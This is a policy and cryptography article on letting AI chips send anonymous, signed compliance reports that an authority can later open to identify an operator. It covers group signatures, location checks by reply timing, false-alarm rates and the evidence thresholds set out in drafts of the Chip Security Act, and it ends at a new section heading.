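# Evidence Thresholds and Due Process for Unmasking an AI Chip

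## How an AI chip can report anonymously and be identified later

AI chips are the processors that companies and governments use, often by the tens of thousands, to train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States restricts their export, especially to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the restrictions, has limited means of checking where chips go after they are sold. One answer is for each chip to send a signed statement about its location, software or use to the regulator, or to a treaty body if countries ever agree to limit AI.

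A regulator that collected such statements from every chip would also learn who runs how many chips and where, and many operators and states would resist sharing that information. With cryptography, a chip can prove that it is on a list of registered chips without revealing which one it is, while an authority keeps a secret that can identify the chip behind any one report. Using that secret is called unmasking the chip or, among cryptographers, opening the report. It is harder to decide what evidence should justify unmasking a chip and what rights the exposed company should have.

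No scheme of this kind operates for AI chips today, so arguments about it have to draw on chip-tracking bills, smuggling cases, arms-control treaties, surveillance law and the mathematics of anonymous signatures.

### What a chip signs

An attestation is a statement about a chip's state, location or activity, signed by the chip. The manufacturer stores a private key, which is a secret number, in each chip's hardware and records the matching public key. The chip computes a signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, and nobody without the private key can produce one that passes. The check also fails if someone alters the message after it is signed. To stop an operator from reusing an old report, the verifier first sends a new random number, which the chip must sign along with its statement.

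In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how current AI chips perform attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a unique key embedded in it. They would use this to check a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip is near. Timing errors limit what an odd result proves.

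A signature shows which key signed a statement, but little else. Whether the statement is true depends on the hardware and software that composed it, and on nobody having copied the key out of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a sealed enclosure that wipes the private key when it detects tampering.

### Hiding one chip among many

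An ordinary attestation identifies the chip, because the verifier has to know which chip's public key to check it against. With a group signature, the verifier uses the same public key for every chip in the group.

*Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, by Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, sets out the standard design. A group manager, which here would be whoever registers the chips, holds a signing key. When a chip joins, it obtains a secret value $y$, and the manager signs $y$ without seeing it. The chip stores $y$ and the signature. To send a report $M$, the chip attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the sender holds a secret value signed by the manager and reveals nothing else. If the proof passes, the verifier knows that some registered chip sent $M$. A diverted chip still has its secret value and signature, so its proofs pass too.

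In classic group signatures, the manager can trace a signature to its signer. Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), the scheme that Intel's SGX secure processors use, removes this power by design, so not even the manager can identify the sender. A scheme that allows openings has to keep the power to trace. In the usual construction, the chip encrypts its own identity under the opening authority's public key and attaches the ciphertext to the report. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the encrypted identity matches the membership card, so a chip that encrypted another chip's identity could not complete the proof. Fresh randomness in each encryption makes two reports from one chip look unrelated to everyone except the authority.

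However, the authority's secret can open every report ever sent. The mathematics doesn't prevent unjustified openings, so the restraint has to come from rules and from the choice of who holds the secret.

Designers can also decide how far a regulator may link reports to each other. In the version of EPID that SGX uses, a signature can include a token, $R_B = f_y(B)$, computed from the chip's secret $y$ and a public label $B$ called the basename. A chip always produces the same token for the same label. If the label were the date, a regulator could tell that one chip had reported twice on Monday but could not match its Monday reports to its Tuesday ones.

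The signature hides only which key signed the report, so a report that comes from a company's own network address or gives exact coordinates identifies the operator without anyone opening the signature. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects performance data from GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) for chip designers. It hides the network address by sending each upload through Tor, an anonymity network, by a new route. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) studies proofs that a device's position meets some condition, which reveal nothing more about where the device is. One suggested use is proving that a GPU is running inside a US data centre.

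### From a report to an operator's name

Suppose a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia sends a report that looks wrong. An opening would then go like this:

1. The regulator checks the group signature on the report, confirms that a registered chip sent it, and stores it.
2. A requester, for instance a BIS enforcement office, points to that stored report and gives the opening authority its reasons for wanting the sender's identity.
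3. The opening authority weighs the reasons against whatever standard the law or treaty sets, and agrees or refuses.
4. If it agrees, it applies the opening secret to that one report.
5. The result is a chip identity, in practice a key or an entry number. (A well-designed scheme also produces a proof that the opening is correct, so that the authority cannot simply name a chip it dislikes.)
6. The keeper of the registry looks up that identity and finds the buyer, the operator and the approved location.
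7. The requester receives the operator's name.

The cryptography covers steps 1, 4 and 5. Step 6 may be the weakest in practice, because it needs a registry that does not yet exist. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS build a central registry of chip serial numbers and ownership records, but they doubt it could cover re-exports from every third country, because some governments may not cooperate. Chips often pass from a distributor to one of many small resellers before they reach a customer. A registry that missed the last sale would return the name of a company that no longer has the chip.

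Serial numbers are also a poor way to index chips. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation. A registry used to unmask chips would have to tie each record to the key inside the chip.

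Even a perfect opening shows only that the key registered to a certain chip signed a certain report. It does not show that the operator broke a rule, because a thief may have taken the chip, the operator may have sold it lawfully before the records were updated, or the location check may have been wrong. It also does not show what the chip computed, unless the report included a statement about that. And if a chip's key has leaked, an outsider can sign with it and frame an honest owner, a risk that Faonio and colleagues stress. Avellar and Grunewald treat verification as a way to detect possible violations, with enforcement only after an investigation confirms them, so an opening should be treated as grounds to start an investigation.

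### Why operators want anonymity and regulators want an exception

Anyone who could read or steal a stream of identified reports could work out how many chips a company runs, at which sites, and when a new cluster comes online. A rival could use that to estimate the size of the company's next training run. For a defence ministry, the same facts are military secrets. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say companies are likely to worry about trade secrets, and warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance. They want guardrails on how third parties access and use the information. Petrie and colleagues argue that major powers will not limit their own AI work without credible assurance about their rivals, and that today's ways of providing it require enough transparency to compromise national security.

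On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit within US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claimed that US experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control.

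Anonymous reports would probably have answered only part of that complaint. They do not affect remote shutdown, and an opening secret in American hands would itself allow tracking. Users would also have to trust the hardware. Faonio and colleagues point out that users can observe a closed chip only from outside, and that a subverted chip could hide identifying information in the random numbers used in its signatures while the signatures still passed every check. They propose a "sanitizer", a separate device that could run on the operator's network gateway and re-randomise each signature before it leaves the building. They designed it for EPID, which has no opening mechanism. A version for openable signatures would have to re-randomise them while leaving the encrypted identity intact, which seems feasible but would take further design work.

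With full anonymity, on the other hand, a regulator could not trace a report to a particular chip. If a report under EPID placed a chip in a forbidden country, the regulator would know that some registered chip was there but would have no way to find out which. EPID does allow a kind of revocation, in which the verifier puts the offending signature on a list. From then on, every chip must prove that its key did not produce any signature on the list, so the offender's later reports fail. But this does not locate the chip, and if the chip can run without sending valid reports, its holder loses nothing. Avellar and Grunewald want anomalies to trigger video or on-site inspections, but an inspector would need to know the chip's address.

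### What exists today

Current chip attestations identify the chip. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips must use a monitoring tool named Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers prove each chip's identity and location, supplies records for BIS audits, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia says the purpose is to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

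The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a slate of chip bills for the annual defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the Act among the three that leaders have agreed to attach. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for a mechanism that can verify whether "the product" has gone to a destination of concern. The text does not explicitly require a chip to identify itself, but checking whether a particular product has gone to such a destination implies that it must.

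Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that inspections, company attestations or timed pings could each satisfy the draft chip-tracking requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it. That dispute concerns chips that identify themselves, and anonymous reporting would require the hardware to do more.

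*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists privacy-preserving verification among the mechanisms that do not yet exist "at governance grade". Several of the parts do exist. SGX processors can attest anonymously, but no authority can open an attestation to identify the processor. Penrose gathers anonymous data from AI chips, and its developers tested it on 32 GPUs and in a simulation of 100,000. However, it is designed to make tracing a contributor impossible and has no registry of chips. The design by Petrie and colleagues would combine signed claims from many chips into one, so that a state could prove its total training compute fell below a limit without giving the exact figure. No published design appears to combine such parts into a report that an authority can open and trace to an operator.

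### Grounds for opening, and a running example

Four situations could lead someone to request an opening. A report may be anomalous, meaning that it differs from what a compliant chip should send. Customs officers or police may seize smuggled hardware and want to find the rest of the shipment. An informant or intelligence service may supply a tip about a data centre, or one state may challenge another under a treaty. Only an anomaly necessarily starts from a report. A seizure or a tip usually starts from a place, a shipment or a company. Someone must then connect it to particular reports, which anonymity is designed to make hard.

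A missing report is also an anomaly, but it is harder to trace because there is nothing to open. A regulator that expects one report per chip can see that ten are missing, but to identify those ten chips by opening reports alone, it would have to open every report it received.

The authority can wrongly unmask a compliant operator, revealing its sites or chip purchases to a government or a rival, or wrongly refuse to unmask a violator. Requiring less evidence makes the first error more common and the second rarer.

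Suppose a register lists 1,000,000 chips, about ten times the number that Fleet Intelligence covers. Each chip sends one anonymous report a day, and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real diversion. The example also assumes that every chip is powered on and connected, since one in a warehouse or on a ship cannot answer a ping, and that the diverted chips keep reporting.

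The base rate, meaning the share of chips in violation before anyone considers any evidence, is then 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%. An authority that opened reports at random would expose a compliant chip 999 times in 1,000 and would need about 1,000 openings, on average, to find its first diverted chip. To be sure of finding them all, it would have to unmask nearly the whole register, including about 999,000 chips whose operators had done nothing wrong. Any ground for opening a report must raise the probability of a violation far above 0.1% before the authority can expect to find a violator behind it.

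## What an anomalous attestation proves

An anomalous report raises the probability of a violation above the 0.1% in the running example. The size of the increase depends on how often compliant chips produce the same anomaly. Compliant chips are so numerous that a fault affecting a small fraction of them can produce more anomalous reports than all the diverted chips together.

### Four kinds of anomaly

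A regulator could see a slow reply to a location check, a wrong firmware measurement, a missing report, or one key in use at two places. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip, and a measurement is a digital fingerprint of it. The chip signs the measurement so that a verifier can compare it with a list of approved versions.

| Anomaly | Innocent causes | Guilty causes |
|---|---|---|
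| Slow reply to a location check | Congestion, a changed network route, a new connection at the data centre | Someone moved the chip |
| Wrong firmware measurement | An update that the regulator's list does not yet include, a failed update, a repair | Someone altered the firmware, perhaps to interfere with reporting |
| Missing report | A power cut, a network fault, a broken chip, a chip in transit or storage | The holder disconnected the chip or disabled reporting |
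| One key in two places | A lawful move between two reports, a manufacturing error that gave two chips one key | Someone copied the key |

The pattern of reports across chips often helps explain an anomaly. If thousands of chips send the same unknown measurement on one morning, the manufacturer has probably released an update and the regulator's list is out of date. A single chip whose measurement matches no release deserves more suspicion. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats an impossible position, such as the middle of the Pacific Ocean, as a sign that someone is probably manipulating the chip's report.

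A regulator could notice one key in two places only if reports were linkable, for example through EPID's token with the date as its label. Suppose a server in Johor, Malaysia, times a report carrying a token, and ten minutes later a server in Frankfurt times a report carrying the same token. If both replies were fast, two devices hold the same key, since no chip can travel 10,000 km in ten minutes. This is far better evidence of wrongdoing than a slow reply, but the wrongdoer may not be the registered operator. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip can potentially extract its key, so an opening may name a chip that did not send the report.

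### What the timing of a reply proves

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If the signed reply arrives $t$ milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal has gone out and back in that time, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

$$d_{\max} = \frac{c\,t}{2} \approx 150\,t \ \text{km}.$$

A reply after 4 ms puts the chip within 600 km of the server. If the server is in Johor, the nearest large part of China is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away. A signal needs at least 13 ms to go there and back, so any faster reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Signals travel through glass fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so a reply from Hainan would take about 20 ms even over a perfectly straight cable.

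A slow reply does not prove where a chip is. For a 40 ms reply, the formula allows any location within 6,000 km, which includes both Johor and Shanghai. The chip may be in Shanghai, or in the next building behind a congested link. The check can show that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because any chip's reply can arrive late, while the holder of a distant chip cannot make its reply arrive early.

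IAPS estimates that timing can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but a forger can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. IAPS also warns about dark fibre, which is private cable that carries no other traffic. Replies sent over it can arrive faster than a verifier expects, so a verifier that converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds could place a chip too close. Using the speed of light instead avoids this error, but each reply then gives a wider circle, so the verifier needs servers nearer to the approved sites.

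A regulator can reduce false alarms by timing a chip many times a day and keeping only the fastest reply, since congestion comes and goes while distance stays the same. This method does not help with lasting causes of delay, such as a company routing all its traffic through a headquarters in another country.

IAPS also suggests learning a chip's usual reply time and looking for a sudden change. It concedes that new data-centre connections or shifts in the wider network could also cause such a change, and would treat it as a reason to investigate further. The method would not work with unlinkable reports.

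Anonymity also prevents a regulator from comparing the replying chip's position with the place in its export licence. The regulator can check only whether the chip is somewhere that chips in general may be. IAPS calls this narrower task the Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem, and thinks a solution is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It would detect a chip that moved from Malaysia to China, but not one that passed from an approved Malaysian company to an unapproved one nearby.

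Timing also rules out Tor, which Penrose uses to hide the sender's network address, because every relay adds delay and would make the chip look far away. The chip has to answer the server directly, so whoever runs the server sees the chip's network address. An independent body could run the servers and pass on only a signed "near" or "not near", but operators would then have to trust that body.

### How often a flag is right

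Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged chip really is diverted. Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the detection rate (the share of diverted chips that the check flags) and $f$ the false-alarm rate (the share of compliant chips that it wrongly flags). Then

$$P(\text{diverted} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

If 1,000 of a million chips have been diverted, a check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 900 of them in one day, along with 9,990 compliant chips. About 8% of the flagged chips would be diverted, which is far higher than the 0.1% among all chips. But an authority that opened every flagged report would still expose about eleven compliant chips for each diverted one.

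| False-alarm rate | Diverted chips flagged in a day | Compliant chips flagged in a day | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Catching more diverted chips would hardly make a flag more reliable. Even if the check caught every diverted chip and kept its 1% false-alarm rate, only 9% of flagged chips would be diverted.

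The 90% in the last row also describes only the first day. Suppose BIS recovered all 900 of the diverted chips flagged that day, and nobody diverted any more. On the second day, the check would flag 90 of the remaining 100 diverted chips and about 100 compliant ones, so 47% of flags would be correct. By the third day, the figure would be about 8%. Successful enforcement lowers the base rate, so a threshold that was fair when smuggling was common can become unfair even if the check stays the same. New smuggling would slow this decline, but an authority would still have to revise its estimate of the base rate regularly.

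False alarms also add up over time. If each day's errors were independent, a 1% daily rate would flag about 97% of compliant chips at least once within a year. Even a 0.01% rate would flag about 36,000 compliant chips. An authority should therefore be wary of treating any single flag as enough for an opening, which is a reason to add up several anomalies first.

Real errors would be correlated. One cut cable can delay replies from every chip in a data centre, and a faulty timing server can wrongly flag thousands of chips at several sites. This helps the regulator somewhat, because a thousand late replies at the same server within an hour probably mean a network fault, and the regulator can wait for the repair without unmasking any chips. If smugglers had moved a whole cluster, the replies would stay slow after the repair.

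The 1% and 0.01% rates are assumptions for this example, not measurements from a network of AI chips. A regulator would have to measure the real rate on chips whose location it had confirmed by other means. A trial with no false alarms in $n$ independent checks supports, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would therefore take at least 30,000 independent checks without a false alarm. Fleet Intelligence covers enough GPUs for a trial of that size, but thousands of chips behind one network link would provide far fewer independent checks than thousands at separate sites.

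### How many chips smugglers have diverted

The base rate is even harder to measure, because smugglers hide what they do. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner equates that to one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

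According to Feldgoise, indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models based on those cases. Feldgoise stresses how uncertain the results are, because they depend heavily on how much smuggling remains hidden. The true total is twice the known total if 50% is hidden, and ten times the known total if 90% is hidden.

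By Bayes' rule, that fivefold difference changes the share of flags that are correct. If the register in the running example held 5,000 diverted chips instead of 1,000, the check with the 1% false-alarm rate would flag 4,500 diverted chips and 9,950 compliant ones, so 31% of flags would be correct instead of 8%. The 450,000 estimate could imply a higher share. If those chips came from a worldwide stock of 10 million (a round number for illustration, not an estimate), the base rate would be 4.5% and about 81% of flags would be correct.

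However, past smuggling is a poor guide to the rate of diversion among chips on a future register. Many smuggled chips would never have been enrolled, and smugglers who knew that chips reported their location would prefer ones they could keep silent. The share of diverted chips could therefore be far lower among chips that still send reports than among all chips. A low assumed base rate, such as 0.1%, is the cautious choice when deciding whether to expose an operator, because it lowers the estimated probability that a flagged chip was diverted.

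The base rate will also vary from group to group. A chip sold through several small resellers is probably more likely to be diverted than one that a large cloud company bought directly. If a report proved which sales channel its chip came through, the authority could weigh the same anomaly differently for each channel. But this would expose honest customers of small resellers more often, and knowing the channel would make their chips easier to identify without an opening.

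### CSET's comparison of ways to check location

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of location check in a 2026 CSET report, which Feldgoise describes in the interview. An inspector can visit the site, ask the operator to mail in a chip, or inspect by video. A company can use inventory software. A chip can also support geolocation through GPS, the networks it connects to, or timed replies (which CSET calls ping-based location verification). The researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

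They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably combine a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. But Feldgoise says that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

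Avellar and Grunewald make a similar recommendation but rate some of the methods that CSET rejected more favorably. They consider video inspections moderately effective and random return requests, in which an exporter or regulator tells a customer at short notice to send back a particular chip, highly effective. CSET's mail-in inspections sound much like return requests, so the two groups seem to disagree about how easily a smuggler could cheat that test. Both agree that a timing anomaly should lead to a closer look, which is the most important point for unmasking.

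In an anonymous scheme, inspectors would normally have to open a report, unmasking the chip, to learn where to go. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the authority would open about twelve reports for each diverted chip it found. Diverted chips found per dollar is a sensible measure for an agency with as little money as BIS, but a regulator that had to unmask chips before inspecting them would also need to count the compliant operators it exposed.

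### Reporting triggers in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest US lawmakers have come to specifying how much an anomaly should count. Its drafts contain two quite different triggers for when a company must report to BIS, but none for when an authority may unmask anyone.

In May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under that version, a company with an export licence would have to promptly report any "credible information" it obtained that a chip was somewhere other than the location in its licence application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. An August 2025 amendment kept the same trigger (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

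The March 2026 committee text, which Rehman quotes, replaced it with a test of whether the security mechanism works. The Commerce Department's final rule would have to require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had *not* been diverted to a destination of concern. The rule would allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism first. Huizenga's June 28, 2026, version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), uses the same trigger but provides only that the rule "may include" it, so Commerce could leave it out.

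"Credible information" puts the burden on whoever suspects diversion. The May 2025 bill does not define the phrase, but a single slow reply would arguably not qualify if only 8% of such replies came from diverted chips, and probably would if 90% did. Under the fail-to-confirm trigger, a slow reply is enough if the chip still cannot prove its position after the repair period, however likely the chip is to be compliant.

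The drafts differ most in how they treat a missing report. It is hardly credible information that a chip has moved, but it is plainly a failure to confirm. Chips spend weeks in ships and warehouses, so Commerce would have to define "reasonable time" generously or exempt chips not yet in service. The repair period lets short-lived faults clear before anyone reports them, but its usefulness depends on how quickly an honest operator can notice and fix a problem.

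The newer trigger accepts a wider range of proof, but it covers diversion only to countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce names. The May 2025 trigger covered any departure from the licence, including a move from Malaysia to Indonesia or a sale to a neighbouring company. An anonymous report could be enough to show diversion under the newer trigger, but showing a departure from the licence requires knowing which licence applies.

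Fail-to-confirm therefore suits anonymous reporting better, but on its own it would be a poor ground for an opening. If it were enough in the running example, with a 1% false-alarm rate, up to 9,990 compliant chips a day would qualify for opening, minus any cleared during the repair period. Fail-to-confirm makes more sense as a reason for an operator to check its own equipment.

### Commerce's own record of chips

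Both the 2025 bill and the June 2026 amendment would also allow Commerce to verify the ownership and location of any exported chip "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", without requiring any level of suspicion. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every such chip. Under the 2025 bill, only licence holders would have to supply information for that record. The June 2026 amendment would extend that duty to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. It would also carry over the export-control law's limits on court review.

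If Commerce used these powers fully, it would have the registry needed to open an anonymous report and identify the chip behind it. Anonymity would then give operators little privacy from Commerce, which would already know who was supposed to be running which chips and where, but it would still protect them from outsiders who intercepted or stole the reports. Commerce would still have reason to open anomalous reports, because its registry would show where each chip was supposed to be, and opening a report could show which entry was false.

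The power is optional, and Rehman wants Congress to make the record compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with verifying a treaty later. Rehman says the post is not deeply researched and was written without legal experience. It does not discuss how such a record would affect operators' privacy.

The amendment would require Commerce to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing any later "enhanced" mechanisms, which could be an opening for anonymous reporting. It does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism such as a kill switch. A scheme of openable anonymous reports would therefore have the best chance under the Act if it could run as firmware on existing chips.

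### Objections, replies and the defence bill

Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, objected in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (May 2025) that tracking cannot work at scale, that smugglers could fake or disable location signals, and that lawful companies would bear the cost, including the cost of reporting false positives. Hoefer also pointed out that location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

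Hoefer writes that smugglers could route location pings through proxy networks, but a proxy adds delay, so it cannot make a distant chip look near. The point about context holds, and the Bayes calculation supports the one about false positives unless the false-alarm rate is very low.

Cost looks like a weaker objection. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure covers the checks but not the work lawful operators must do to explain false alarms.

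The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "untested" and potentially infeasible. Representative Foster's contrary account depends on private conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Foster as saying that Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and reports that the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. Nvidia's decision in November to require Fleet Intelligence at cloud companies abroad is better evidence that some form of tracking is feasible. It does not show how often such tracking would wrongly flag a compliant chip, and "untested" remains a fair description on that point.

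Supporters of the bill emphasise the harm from missing a smuggled chip. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that access to computing power is the main limit on Chinese AI companies. It quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. If that is right, each smuggled chip is worth a great deal to its buyer, and a regulator has reason to accept more false alarms. This justifies a low threshold for starting an inquiry. The case for a low threshold for revealing an operator's identity is less clear, since it would harm compliant operators without benefiting them.

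The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill.

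According to Faisal, Tim Scott's approval on December 3 was the last that the three measures needed. At a Senate hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, wants every chip exported from the United States to carry a tag showing its destination country. As of December 4, Congress had not released the text of the compromise, so it was unclear which reporting trigger, if any, the final Act would contain.

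## Counting repeated anomalies before identifying a chip

If only 8% of flagged chips are diverted, an authority needs more evidence before it names an operator. The obvious evidence is another anomaly from the same chip, because a compliant chip is seldom flagged on several days in a month, while a chip in the wrong country is flagged almost every day. If reports are fully unlinkable, the regulator cannot check for this. In the running example, it would receive about 10,890 flagged reports today and a similar number tomorrow, and could not tell whether they came from the same chips.

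### What five anomalies in a month would show

Suppose for the moment that the regulator could keep a count for each chip. Every chip sends 30 reports in 30 days, and the check wrongly flags 1% of compliant reports, each independently of the others. The chance that a compliant chip collects at least five flags is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{30}\binom{30}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{30-k}\approx 0.0000116,$$

or about 1 in 86,000. Of the 999,000 compliant chips, about 12 would reach five. A diverted chip, which the check flags 90% of the time, would collect about 27 flags, so practically all 1,000 diverted chips would reach five if they kept reporting.

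| Flags required in 30 days | Compliant chips that reach it | Share of chips reaching it that are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 36,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 3,300 | 23% |
| 4 | 220 | 82% |
| 5 | 12 | 99% |

Counting flags also remains more reliable than acting on a single flag when enforcement has left few diverted chips. If only 100 diverted chips remained, about 89% of the chips that reached five flags would still be diverted ones.

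However, the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. At 2% instead of 1%, about 300 compliant chips would reach five flags each month, roughly 26 times as many. A small error in measuring the rate would therefore lead a regulator to badly misjudge how many innocent operators would be affected. Even at 1%, the 12 chips a month add up to about 140 a year.

### A pseudonym that lasts for a month

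One way to count is to give each chip a temporary pseudonym. EPID's token can serve as one because it stays the same as long as the basename does. EPID is a variant of direct anonymous attestation, a method that billions of devices support. Chen, Hough and El Kassem's *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation* describes the method as a kind of group signature in which user-controlled linking replaces opening.

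A monthly count would work as follows:

1. The regulator publishes one basename for the month and rejects reports that use any other. (The user would lose control over linking, which the original design protects.)
2. Each chip attaches its token for that basename and proves that it computed it correctly.
3. The regulator files every report under its token and marks the flagged ones.
4. When a token has five flags, the regulator has a case against a pseudonym. It still needs an opening to learn the name.
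5. The next month's basename gives every chip a new token.

The file under each token would also hold the chip's good replies. A fast reply on the 20th shows that the key was near the server that day, even if the replies on the 3rd and 4th were slow. The file would also show gaps in reporting. If a chip reports four times and then goes silent, its token has 26 missing days, and the authority could open one of the four reports. If a chip stays silent all month, the authority has no report to open.

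The token reduces privacy. If one report reveals the operator, for instance through its network address, the token links the other 29 to the same operator. A shorter period would link fewer reports but also catch fewer repeats. Flags on either side of a month's end are not counted together, so a smuggler who knew the threshold could spread them across months to stay below it.

### Identities that appear after too many uses

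In *k*-times anonymous authentication, a user stays anonymous for a fixed number of uses, and exceeding the limit reveals who the user is. No authority has to hold a key that can unmask users. In *How to Win the Clone Wars* (2006), Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues designed a version in which the allowance renews every period. One of their examples is a network of sensors in cars that report on road conditions. Honest sensors should stay anonymous, but someone who captured one could use its key to send false reports in bulk.

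Each sensor can make $n$ tokens per period. Every token has a serial number, which the sensor computes from its secret, the period and the token's position in the allowance. A sensor that needs one token too many therefore has to repeat a serial number. The token also carries a tag

$$E = P \cdot Z^{R},$$

where $P$ is the sensor's public key, $R$ is a random number that the verifier picks, and $Z$ is a value that only the sensor can compute and that stays the same for a given serial number. One tag reveals nothing, because $Z$ masks $P$. If the sensor repeats the serial number, the verifier gets a second tag, $E' = P \cdot Z^{R'}$, and can solve for both unknowns:

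$$Z = (E/E')^{1/(R-R')}, \qquad P = E/Z^{R}.$$

If the limit is one report a day, a copied key that reported from both Johor and Frankfurt on the same day would expose the key's registered owner, whether or not the owner had done anything wrong.

Slow replies are harder to count with this scheme, because it counts uses. The regulator could demand a token for every flagged report and allow each chip four tokens a month, so that a fifth demand would force the chip to reuse one. But the holder of a diverted chip could refuse the fifth demand, and a dishonest regulator could flag a compliant chip five times, because the cryptography does not check whether a flag was deserved.

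An honest sensor might also repeat a token after a hardware breakdown or a clock error, so Camenisch and colleagues added glitch protection. If a sensor repeats no tokens, it stays fully unlinkable. If it makes between one and $m$ repeats, where $m$ is a set limit, the repeated tokens can be linked to each other under a pseudonym, but the sensor stays anonymous. If it makes more than $m$ repeats in a monitoring interval, anyone holding the tokens can compute its public key. One version uses overlapping intervals, which would help count flags on either side of a month's end together.

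This gradual loss of anonymity suits chips better than giving every chip a monthly token, because only chips that had caused trouble would become linkable. Another extension lets a verifier prove to outsiders that a user broke the limit, but does not let it frame a user who didn't. Yet another lets the issuer and verifiers compute all of a violator's tokens, past and future. An operator would then lose anonymity for its whole reporting history because of one bad month, which seems excessive when the evidence is only strong enough to start an investigation.

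### Splitting an identity into shares

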